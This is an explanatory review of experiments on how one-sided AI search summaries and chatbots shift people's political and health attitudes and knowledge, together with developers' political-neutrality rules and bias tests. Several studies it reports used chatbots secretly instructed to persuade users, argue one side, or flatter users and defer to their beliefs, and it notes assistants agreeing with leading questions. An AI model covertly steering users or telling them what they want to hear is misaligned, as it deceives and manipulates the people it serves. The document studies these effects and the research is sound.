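An audit can show that an answer leaves out one side, but to find out whether this changes anyone's mind, researchers have to show people different answers and compare their views afterwards. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 2,004 US adults. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before analysing the results, which makes it harder to select favourable findings later.

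### What people saw

Each participant looked at a mock page of search results on one of four topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified (GMO) foods. The query was neutral, such as "what should i know about raw milk?" Of the 12 results, shown in random order, four described benefits, four described harms, and four gave only background, such as how pasteurisation works. The links didn't open, and the researchers made up the web addresses so that a familiar publisher's name wouldn't sway anyone.

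About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw an "AI Overview" of roughly 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it from the same 12 results, with instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms.

The benefit summary for raw milk listed four short points: it contains bacteria that help lactose-intolerant people digest it, may protect children from asthma and allergies, is believed to strengthen the immune system, and keeps its full nutritional value. It left out the dangerous germs, although results on the same page described them. The harm summary listed E. coli, Salmonella, kidney failure and paralysis, but left out the asthma research.

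The experiment therefore reproduces a fault in which the search results include both sides but the summary gives only one. A reader could have noticed the omission by looking further down the page.

### How far their views moved

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. To measure attitudes, Xu and colleagues asked them to rate an action, such as drinking raw milk, from bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise, and averaged the three ratings. They also asked how likely participants were to take that action and how strongly they supported a policy such as restricting the sale of raw milk.

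The table compares the groups that saw a summary with the group that saw none. The first number is the difference in scale points, and the number in brackets is the standardised effect size.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intended behaviour | +0.15 (0.09), could be chance | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (0.04), could be chance | −0.34 (−0.23) |

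A standardised effect size is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Attitudes in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a shift of 0.38 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a benefit summary was more favourable than about 60% of those who saw no summary, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

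These shifts are small, since researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium, but they came from a single page that people looked at for about a minute and a half. The gap between the two summaries is also larger than either shift alone. Both groups had the same 12 results in front of them, but the average attitude was 3.81 after a benefit summary and 3.05 after a harm summary, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

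People who saw a summary spent an average of about 99 seconds on the page, compared with 86 seconds for those who didn't. The extra reading time wouldn't explain why the two summaries moved people in opposite directions.

When Xu and colleagues compared warnings and praise directly, the difference in the strength of their effects could have been due to chance on all three outcomes. The table therefore doesn't establish that only warnings affect behaviour and policy views. The policy scores are also hard to interpret. The sample statement favours restricting raw milk, so a warning should have raised the score, but the score fell. Xu and colleagues describe this as a move towards the summary's position, which implies that they reversed the scale.

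The experiment measured how much people's views changed, and some people should have changed their views. The risk of infection from raw milk is well established, so the harm summary was closer to a fair answer than the benefit summary was. The researchers corrected any false information afterwards. Trials of factual knowledge address the separate question of whether chatbots leave people better informed.

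### Top of the page or further down

A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but had no detectable extra effect on intentions or policy support. The difference in attitudes was clear only for harm summaries, which lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top than in the middle (an effect size of 0.17). For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance.

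Moving a summary down the page wouldn't remove its influence. The average attitudes of people who saw it in the middle of the page still differed from the no-summary group's by 0.31 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms.

Order had a much larger effect when people saw one source at a time. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of the reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage. The researchers made a second version of Amazon's own summaries by reversing the judgments, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

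According to the study's statistical model, a summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it after. Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones. When people read the summary first, a negative one moved attitudes by almost 1.5 points and a positive one by 0.3. Part of that gap may exist because people had just read the seller's description, which left them little room to become more favourable.

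The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came first or second, and when the reviews and summary disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. This is encouraging for anyone who reads the pages behind a search summary, though most people don't. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summary had influenced them more. People may be less willing to change their minds about abortion than about a dog lead, so these effect sizes probably don't carry over to politics.

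### Who moved more

Xu and colleagues also looked at whether some people were easier to influence. They had not made predictions about this, so the results are more tentative than the main ones.

Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew less about the topic. Harm summaries showed no such pattern for attitudes, and there was weak evidence that they had more effect on the intentions of people who knew more. Trust in AI had a somewhat broader influence. People who trusted AI more shifted their attitudes and intentions further after a benefit summary. After a harm summary, they shifted their intentions and policy views further, but not their attitudes.

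The researchers asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page. Reading several surprising claims about fluoride might have led some people to rate their own knowledge lower, which would make unfamiliar people look more persuadable than they are.

Another preregistered experiment supports the finding on familiarity but contradicts the one on trust. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants saw AI search answers slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. Attitudes shifted less among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting, and also among people who trusted AI. In Xu's experiment, greater trust went with larger shifts. Because the two experiments disagree, it is too early to say that people who distrust AI are less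 swayed by one-sided summaries.

### One-sided against balanced answers

Xu and colleagues didn't include a balanced summary, so we can't tell from their results how much less people's views would have shifted if they had read both sides. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, made that comparison in a pilot for a larger experiment. They built their own chatbot with web search and recruited 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

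For about a week in July 2026, the chatbot followed one of two hidden instructions whenever a user brought up social media. One was to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, and the other was to give the benefits and harms roughly equal weight. The instructions also covered searching, so the one-sided chatbot worded its queries to find evidence of benefits, cited the pages that supported them and didn't look for others, while the balanced one searched for both benefits and harms. The researchers paid participants to discuss the topic.

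In a survey that week, users of the one-sided version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than users of the balanced version. The gap fell to 0.10 three weeks later, was between 0.06 and 0.08 for some weeks, and was 0.03 at about nine weeks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The longest-lasting change was in what people believed about scientists' views. Eight weeks after the pilot, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A one-sided answer can therefore mislead people about whether experts agree, as well as about the subject itself.

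The pilot wasn't preregistered, and about a third of the people assigned to a version didn't answer the first survey. It also changed the searches and the arguments together, so nobody can tell which of them changed people's views. Still, of these experiments, it most closely resembles an assistant searching for one side only. The effect was modest and mostly temporary.

A summary can also favor one side without leaving out an argument or getting a fact wrong. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia text, and others read one of three factually accurate GPT-4o summaries. The researchers then asked for opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are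 appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The second row matters most for ordinary use because nobody had asked for a slant. Its effect is small and wasn't detectable within any of the three political groups separately. The comparison with Wikipedia shows only that the two texts lead readers to slightly different views, not that Wikipedia is neutral. The study covers two events and one old model, so it can't show how today's assistants lean.

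Balanced summaries can also mislead readers. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested AI summaries of political discussion threads on 144 people. Readers conformed more to the majority when they were shown the percentage of commenters who agreed. According to Wang and colleagues' account of the same research in *First Impressions*, the summaries also led people to see polarised threads as balanced.

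People seem to accept balanced answers more widely than one-sided ones. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* collected 29,736 reactions to AI answers. Balanced answers did best at winning equal approval from liberals and conservatives on 60% of issues, while the next most successful type of answer did best on 15%. But people generally approved of a balanced answer less than of one that took their own side, which gives companies a commercial reason to build chatbots that agree with their users.

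### When people choose their own questions

Xu's participants looked at a page about a question the researchers had picked and answered the survey straight afterwards. In daily life, people may never ask about fluoride, or may ask in a way that already favours one side.

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 of their chatbot's users to different versions of it for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

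The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open argument moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. The other is that the argument had little effect on the users who did see it, an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a sentence or two in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore.

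Experiments that put a persuasive text in front of everyone will therefore overstate the text's effect on the public as a whole. This probably applies less strongly to Xu's result, because a search summary reaches users when they have just typed a question. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions in the main experiment, and they point out that drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect.

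### A result page followed by a podcast

Some AI tools, such as Google's NotebookLM, can turn web pages into a podcast in which two artificial voices discuss them. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 US adults both a page of search results with a short AI overview and a NotebookLM podcast on the same topic. The six topics ranged from whether obesity is a disease to whether abortion should be legal. The page and the podcast both supported a statement on the topic, both opposed it or were both neutral. About half of the participants started with the page and the rest with the podcast. All of them rated their opinion on a seven-point scale at the start, between the page and the podcast, and at the end.

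About 41% did not change their opinion. Another 25% held their original view more strongly, 17% held it less strongly, and 17% switched sides.

The paper reports that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more, with an effect size of 0.10, but its own analysis doesn't support this. The difference was in people's opinions before they had read or heard anything, and the tests found no significant effect of order on later changes. The share of people whose attitudes didn't change was almost identical, at 41.6% for podcast first and 41.2% for page first.

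People who began with a podcast supporting the statement moved 0.64 points further in its favour than those who began with a neutral podcast. People who read the page first and then heard an opposing podcast moved 0.51 points further against the statement than the neutral group. Both shifts came immediately after the podcast. Slanted result pages had no detectable effect of their own.

A likely reason is that every version of the page had five results leaning each way and only their order changed, whereas the researchers told NotebookLM to focus on one side. If so, leaving a side out matters more than ranking it lower, which would also fit Xu's finding that the presence of a summary mattered more than its position. The evidence is weak, however, because these were the only two significant results among eight comparisons. Even with no real effects, there would be about a one-in-three chance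 of at least one significant result.

Participants found the podcasts easy to follow but complained that they couldn't check the sources. A listener doesn't even have a link to ignore.

### Labels and warnings

Xu's experiment had no human-written summary for comparison, so it can't show whether people were persuaded because the text came from AI or would have believed the same words from anyone. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans policy messages, on subjects such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes, and varied whether a label named AI or a human expert as the author. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost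 10 points and that the label didn't change this effect, although most participants believed the label.

This suggests that most of the effect came from the arguments, so the words "AI Overview" above a summary probably do little to make readers more cautious. About 19% of Xu's participants didn't correctly answer whether their page had contained an AI summary, and leaving them out of the analysis gave similar results.

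Labeling a text as AI-written does not replace attribution, because the label doesn't identify who is behind a claim or what they want. None of these experiments tested whether readers become more cautious when a sentence names a source with a stake in its claim, so the null result for AI labels is no reason to give up on attribution.

Evidence on whether warnings about bias help is mixed. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reprints the abstract of an experiment in which an AI writing assistant suggested text favouring one side. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, most didn't notice the bias, and a warning before or after they used the assistant didn't reduce the shift. But Velez and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies with more hopeful results. One found that chatbots persuade people less when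 people see them as politically biased, and the other found that a brief lesson about AI gives some protection.

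## What people learn from chatbots compared with ordinary search

The experiments on one-sided summaries measured people's attitudes, not how much they knew afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, did measure knowledge and found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

### A survey after the 2024 UK election

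*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey and a set of trials. The survey reached 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the research, describes the 13% as having used chatbots to seek information directly relevant to their vote. But the survey asked about chatbot use in the past four weeks for any current affairs or political issue, with the election as one example, so someone who had asked only about a foreign war would have counted. When the researchers asked where people had found out about politics, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television. The 13% is therefore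 closer to an upper limit on the share who used chatbots to help them vote.

Most people who had used chatbots for politics were satisfied. 87% thought the answers accurate, and 62% thought them politically neutral.

### How the trials measured learning

In the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,147 people to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, which included vaccines. Before and after their research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics. The statements included a true one that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002 and a false one that 5G networks spread Covid-19. The two topics a person hadn't researched served as a comparison, because answering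 the same questions twice can itself change people's answers.

People who learn something should agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones. Nearly 20 minutes of research widened this gap in agreement only modestly, by 0.26 log-odds (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). If the gain were split evenly, a 50% chance of agreeing would rise to about 53% for a true statement and fall to about 47% for a false one.

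Chatbot users gained 0.02 more than search users, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues regard this as evidence that the two are practically equivalent, because the interval contains the range they had defined in advance as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05. But equivalence normally requires the interval to fit inside the negligible range. The trial found no sign of a difference in learning, but chatbot users could still have learned anywhere from about a third less to about half more than search users. They were a little quicker, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8.

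The list of true and false statements also has problems. The true ones came from reports by think tanks of various political leanings, and think tanks often publish to win support for a policy. One "true" statement was that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy, which is roughly right for electricity but much too high for all energy. A participant who found this out would have lost marks. Both groups rated the same kinds of statements, so such errors probably made the results less precise more than they favoured either tool.

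In a second trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o, either with its ordinary settings or with hidden instructions. Some versions were instructed to flatter the user and defer to their existing beliefs, and others to persuade the user of a randomly chosen view. People learned about as much with these versions as with the ordinary one (a difference of 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). However, the persuasive chatbot was instructed to use only accurate information, so there was little reason to expect its users to believe more false statements.

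The most important limit is that the researchers didn't study chatbots that search the web, so the trials can't show what people learn when an assistant retrieves a campaign's page and repeats it. The trials also covered only one country, four topics and short sessions, and left out chatbots known for a strong political slant. The companies have since replaced the models. One author works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

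### Other trials of learning

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got a similar result in the United States. In two experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, they randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users. They also had a better understanding of the material they had researched than Google users did.

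A chatbot may do better still when it relies on a good source. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which drew on California's official voter guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. They gave some voters BallotBot and others a conventional digital guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. If both groups had much the same information, the advantage probably came from being able to ask questions.

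### Voting advice that informed but seldom swayed

In a study published in *PNAS* in December 2025, Velez, Green and Sevi tested a chatbot that tells people where parties stand on the issues they care about. According to Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, nearly 2,900 US voters under 35 who didn't identify with a party took part in three experiments. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 election.

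The chatbot looked up its answers in party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they had said mattered to them, and by about 4 points on others. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the answers as balanced.

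Sevi suggests that American politics may be so polarised that young people who learned about the parties still didn't want to join a side. Another likely reason is the chatbot's neutral design, which wasn't meant to change anyone's vote.

Conventional voting advice websites can have more effect. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that using these sites during the 2024 UK election shifted people's party preferences in line with the advice they received. The sites typically show users how closely each party matches their answers. That may be more persuasive than an explanation of the parties' positions, although differences between British and American politics could also explain the larger effect. An assistant that names one party, as the models did in the Japanese experiment, is more like a matching website than the neutral chatbot.

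### Asking a chatbot and typing into a search box

An older experiment gave more cause for concern. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether searching by chatting increases selective exposure, people's tendency to look for information that supports their existing views.

Researchers gave each of 115 Americans one of three topics: universal health care, student debt, or federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants had to make at least three searches and write a short essay. Forty used an ordinary search page, 38 used a chatbot, and 37 used a chatbot that added links. All three systems drew on a balanced set of 47 documents per topic. The chatbots ran on GPT-4, and the researchers instructed them to answer neutrally.

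The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The result averaged 1.5% for the search page, 15.0% for the chatbot and 16.2% for the chatbot with links. Chatbot users asked about three and a half questions each, so for every two people there was roughly one more question favouring their view than opposing it. They also wrote longer and more opinionated queries, such as one that included a complaint that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

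The chatbot users' opinions on the topic hardly changed, though, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of the search users. The clearest difference appeared afterwards, when everyone read two new articles, one on each side. People in every group agreed more with the article that matched their view, but the gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale for chatbot users and 0.8 for search users. The evidence for an "echo chamber" therefore comes mainly from the questions people asked and how they judged those two articles.

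People using the search page also favoured their own side when choosing which links to open. On average, they opened 4.5 links to articles they agreed with and 3.3 to articles they disagreed with. Leaving out neutral articles, 58% of the links they opened took their side and 42% didn't, a gap of about 15 points. That gap is about as large as the chatbot users' lean, but it would not show up in a comparison of queries.

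In a second experiment, 148 new participants used a chatbot biased towards or against their view. Each chatbot could retrieve only neutral documents and documents supporting one side. The researchers compared these participants with the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment.

| Chatbot | Lean of questions towards own view | Change in attitude towards own view (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
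| Agreed with the user | 42.9% | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 15.6% | 0.00 |
| Disagreed with the user | 12.3% | 0.08 |

People asked many more questions that favored their own views when the chatbot agreed with them. The evidence that it affected their attitudes was weaker, because the difference from the neutral chatbot fell just short of statistical significance. That comparison also wasn't fully random, since the neutral group had taken part earlier.

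People who used the disagreeing chatbot noticed that it opposed their views, but those who used the agreeing one rated it as hardly more biased than the neutral one. The 62% of users in the UK survey who found chatbots neutral may be right, or they may have used chatbots that shared their views.

### What researchers have found since

Later work supports part of the 2024 finding. Assistants often answer a leading question by agreeing with it, as the tests with zoos and bottled water showed, so people who ask slanted questions can get answers with the same slant.

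A much larger experiment points the other way. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial that *The Washington Post* ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. Among 37,561 readers who used the site's search, some saw only ordinary results, while others saw them below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The study found that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the information they had in common.

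These were real readers with their own questions, which is an advantage over an essay task. But every article came from one newspaper, so the AI answer couldn't draw on a lobby group's website. Reading more varied articles also doesn't necessarily mean encountering more varied opinions.

Some people ask for one side's view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups before voting in a primary. Claude linked to voter guides and recommended Karen Bass for mayor. This voter relied on advocacy but knew which side it came from, unlike the person who asked about the 90-night limit on short-term lets and got the landlords' forecast without being told whose it was.

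### How often people open the links

People rarely open the pages a search summary cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to those results pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

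These percentages match those in an earlier Pew Research Center analysis, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, so the two probably aren't independent. Pew used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them.

The records can't show that the summaries caused people to click less. Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, which would have led to few clicks anyway. The 1% is also a share of visits, not of people. Someone who opens one cited source in 100 such visits could truthfully say they click on links. This helps explain why one in four ChatGPT users say they do.

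People check references only slightly more often when they have a reason to. Participants in the 2024 experiment, who had an essay to write, opened an average of 0.43 references per session, about one for every eight questions. Adding links to the chatbot's answers had very little effect on their questions or opinions.

If the landlords' name appears only on a page cited in an AI Overview, people will click the link to that page in about 1 visit in 100.

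### Knowing the facts and taking a side

People can learn accurate facts from a chatbot and still form an opinion that depends on which facts it included. Whether they believe true statements and reject false ones is therefore a separate outcome from their opinion of a policy.

Suppose researchers test people on ten true facts about the 90-night limit, five that help the landlords' case and five that help the ministry's. One reader gets an answer with four of the landlords' facts, and another gets an answer with two facts from each side. Both learn four facts, so their overall scores rise equally, but the first has heard only reasons to oppose the limit. Researchers could detect this difference by scoring the facts for each side separately.

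The UK trial also measured opinions, using statements such as "Prison sentences should be harsher than they currently are". Researching a topic moved people towards progressive views and away from conservative ones by 0.23, nearly as much as it improved their knowledge on the same statistical scale. Chatbots and search again seem to have had a similar influence (a difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16). It isn't clear why views moved in that direction. The facts people found may have supported progressive positions, or progressive sources may have been easier to find.

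The second trial also doesn't show that a persuasive chatbot has no effect on opinions. Each person's chatbot argued for one of two opposing sets of views, chosen at random, but the statistical model, as Luettgau and colleagues describe it, didn't account for which set. If half of the users moved one way and half moved the other, the shifts would cancel out in the average.

Studies designed to measure persuasion do find that chatbots shift people's views. The Star's *Studies* (2025), an AFP report, describes experiments in which chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots programmed to persuade moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. Arguments backed by evidence worked particularly well, whether or not the evidence was true. So a chatbot can persuade people by informing them, and when its evidence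 is accurate, this would appear as a success on a test of knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute has worked on studies of both how well chatbots inform people and how they change political attitudes. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the institute's joint research on attitude change, with nearly 77,000 UK participants. That work does not contradict the finding that chatbots inform people as well as search does, because the two studies measured different outcomes under different instructions.

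Likewise, someone who read only the summary of raw milk's harms could have scored well on a quiz about infections without knowing there was anything to weigh against those harms.

A search summary may be selective even if no one told it to be. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang and colleagues found that pages with a negative tone contributed less to AI answers than other cited pages did. If that holds for politics, a summary could cite a critic of a policy but use little of the criticism. They also found that Google's AI Overviews used 60% fewer tentative words than GPT-4o-mini did when it answered without searching the web. The two systems use different companies' models, so web search may not explain the gap, but readers of the overviews still saw fewer signs of doubt.

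## What developers and governments require of answers on disputed questions

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should handle political subjects. A model that followed either set would probably not have stated the landlords' forecast about short-term lets as fact. Both companies also test their models for political bias, but neither test scores the choice of sources, which is where that answer first went wrong.

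### The companies' written rules

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026 and trains Claude on it. The document says that Claude should be fair and be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information, avoid volunteering political opinions, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, which would mean "estate tax" rather than "death tax". It should stay accurate on sensitive subjects and try to give several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

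That last condition excuses Claude from finding a second perspective on whether humans are warming the climate, but the passage leaves unclear whose agreement counts as a consensus. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has separate rules for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a stance. Slavery and genocide are exceptions, and the model should say clearly that they are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should give the best arguments for each, with more attention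 to views that have wider acceptance and better evidence. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality".

OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which describes many of the one-sided answers that researchers have found. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. NPR's question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery contained such a premise.

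OpenAI still wants the model to argue one side when a user asks for it, for example by making the case for limiting buildings to three storeys. The DeepTRACE audit used leading questions, such as why we should ban bottled water, so some of the one-sided answers may have complied with OpenAI's rules.

Businesses that build products on these models can also change the defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. OpenAI doesn't allow outside customisation to bias ChatGPT itself in this way.

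The rules are vaguer about which websites to trust. Anthropic's constitution has a line about showing "appropriate skepticism" towards unreliable websites. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media, complains that the document does little to explain how Claude identifies such sites. People who don't share the group's politics could reasonably make the same complaint. Scepticism about unreliable sites also wouldn't have solved the problem with the landlords' post, which accurately reported what the association believed.

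In its public statements about its search summaries, Google mostly describes their limits, such as the risk that they reflect an imbalance in what the web contains. Google says it aims to match web content to the words of the query. This is a standard of relevance, and a summary can meet it by agreeing with a leading question.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model gives both sides of American politics the same quality of help. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approach one subject from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, analyzing evidence and telling funny stories.

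Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. For even-handedness, it compared the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. It also checked whether answers acknowledged the opposing view and whether the model refused the request.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged the opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | at most 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
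| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | at most 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) has the newest scores, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models.

The two columns differ so much because a pair of answers can be even-handed when neither answer is balanced. If a model writes a rousing essay for each party and mentions no objections in either, it does well on the first measure and badly on the second. That is fine when the user asked for a rousing essay. But two people who ask opposite questions about bottled water could each get a thorough one-sided answer, and the pair would still score well on even-handedness.

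The scores are less reliable for comparing companies than they appear, because Claude ran with its usual hidden instructions, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's 89% may understate how even-handed ChatGPT was in ordinary use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also grading its own answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The high agreement suggests that the models grade consistently, but they could share the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

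### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, that vary in both political slant and tone. On immigration, the most heated liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the most heated conservative version declares that the country is being invaded. The neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

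GPT-5 in its thinking mode then scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The fourth fault is close to a one-sided answer, as defined in this reference, except that OpenAI doesn't count it as a fault when the user asks for one side.

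GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, heated questions produced more, and heated liberal questions produced the most. The three most common forms of bias were giving one-sided coverage, stating personal opinions, and amplifying the user's view.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

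These results are now old, as OpenAI retired the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises both companies' tests as opaque. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

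### What happens when the model searches

OpenAI says it left web search out of its test because separate systems retrieve and select sources. Anthropic's description of its paired prompts doesn't mention web search. A model could therefore do well on both tests and still build its answer from a single campaign's page when it searches the web.

Anthropic tested whether Claude searches the web when it should, using more than 600 prompts about the midterms, such as a request for the list of candidates. Opus 4.7 searched in 92% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. But a model could get a perfect score by searching every time, even if the only source it opened was the Kalamazoo Beacon.

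For questions about how to vote, the companies have largely avoided the problem by choosing the source themselves. Tech Policy Press reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic draw on Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, and that OpenAI takes election results from the Associated Press. This works for facts such as registration deadlines, which election officials know, but nobody has the same authority to say whether a candidate's housing plan is good.

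A chatbot's sources and its answers can lean in opposite directions. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, including Truth Search, which runs on Donald Trump's social network. Truth Search cited only a few outlets, all conservative, yet its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, which may be why they had so little influence on its answers. Detecting this mismatch required checking both the sources and the answers.

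Researchers could fairly easily run Anthropic's paired prompts with search switched on and record who published each page the model used. They could then see whether a question from one side leads to news reports while the same question from the other side leads to campaign sites.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It doesn't regulate the models that companies offer the public, though a company that wants government contracts may prefer not to maintain two versions of its model.

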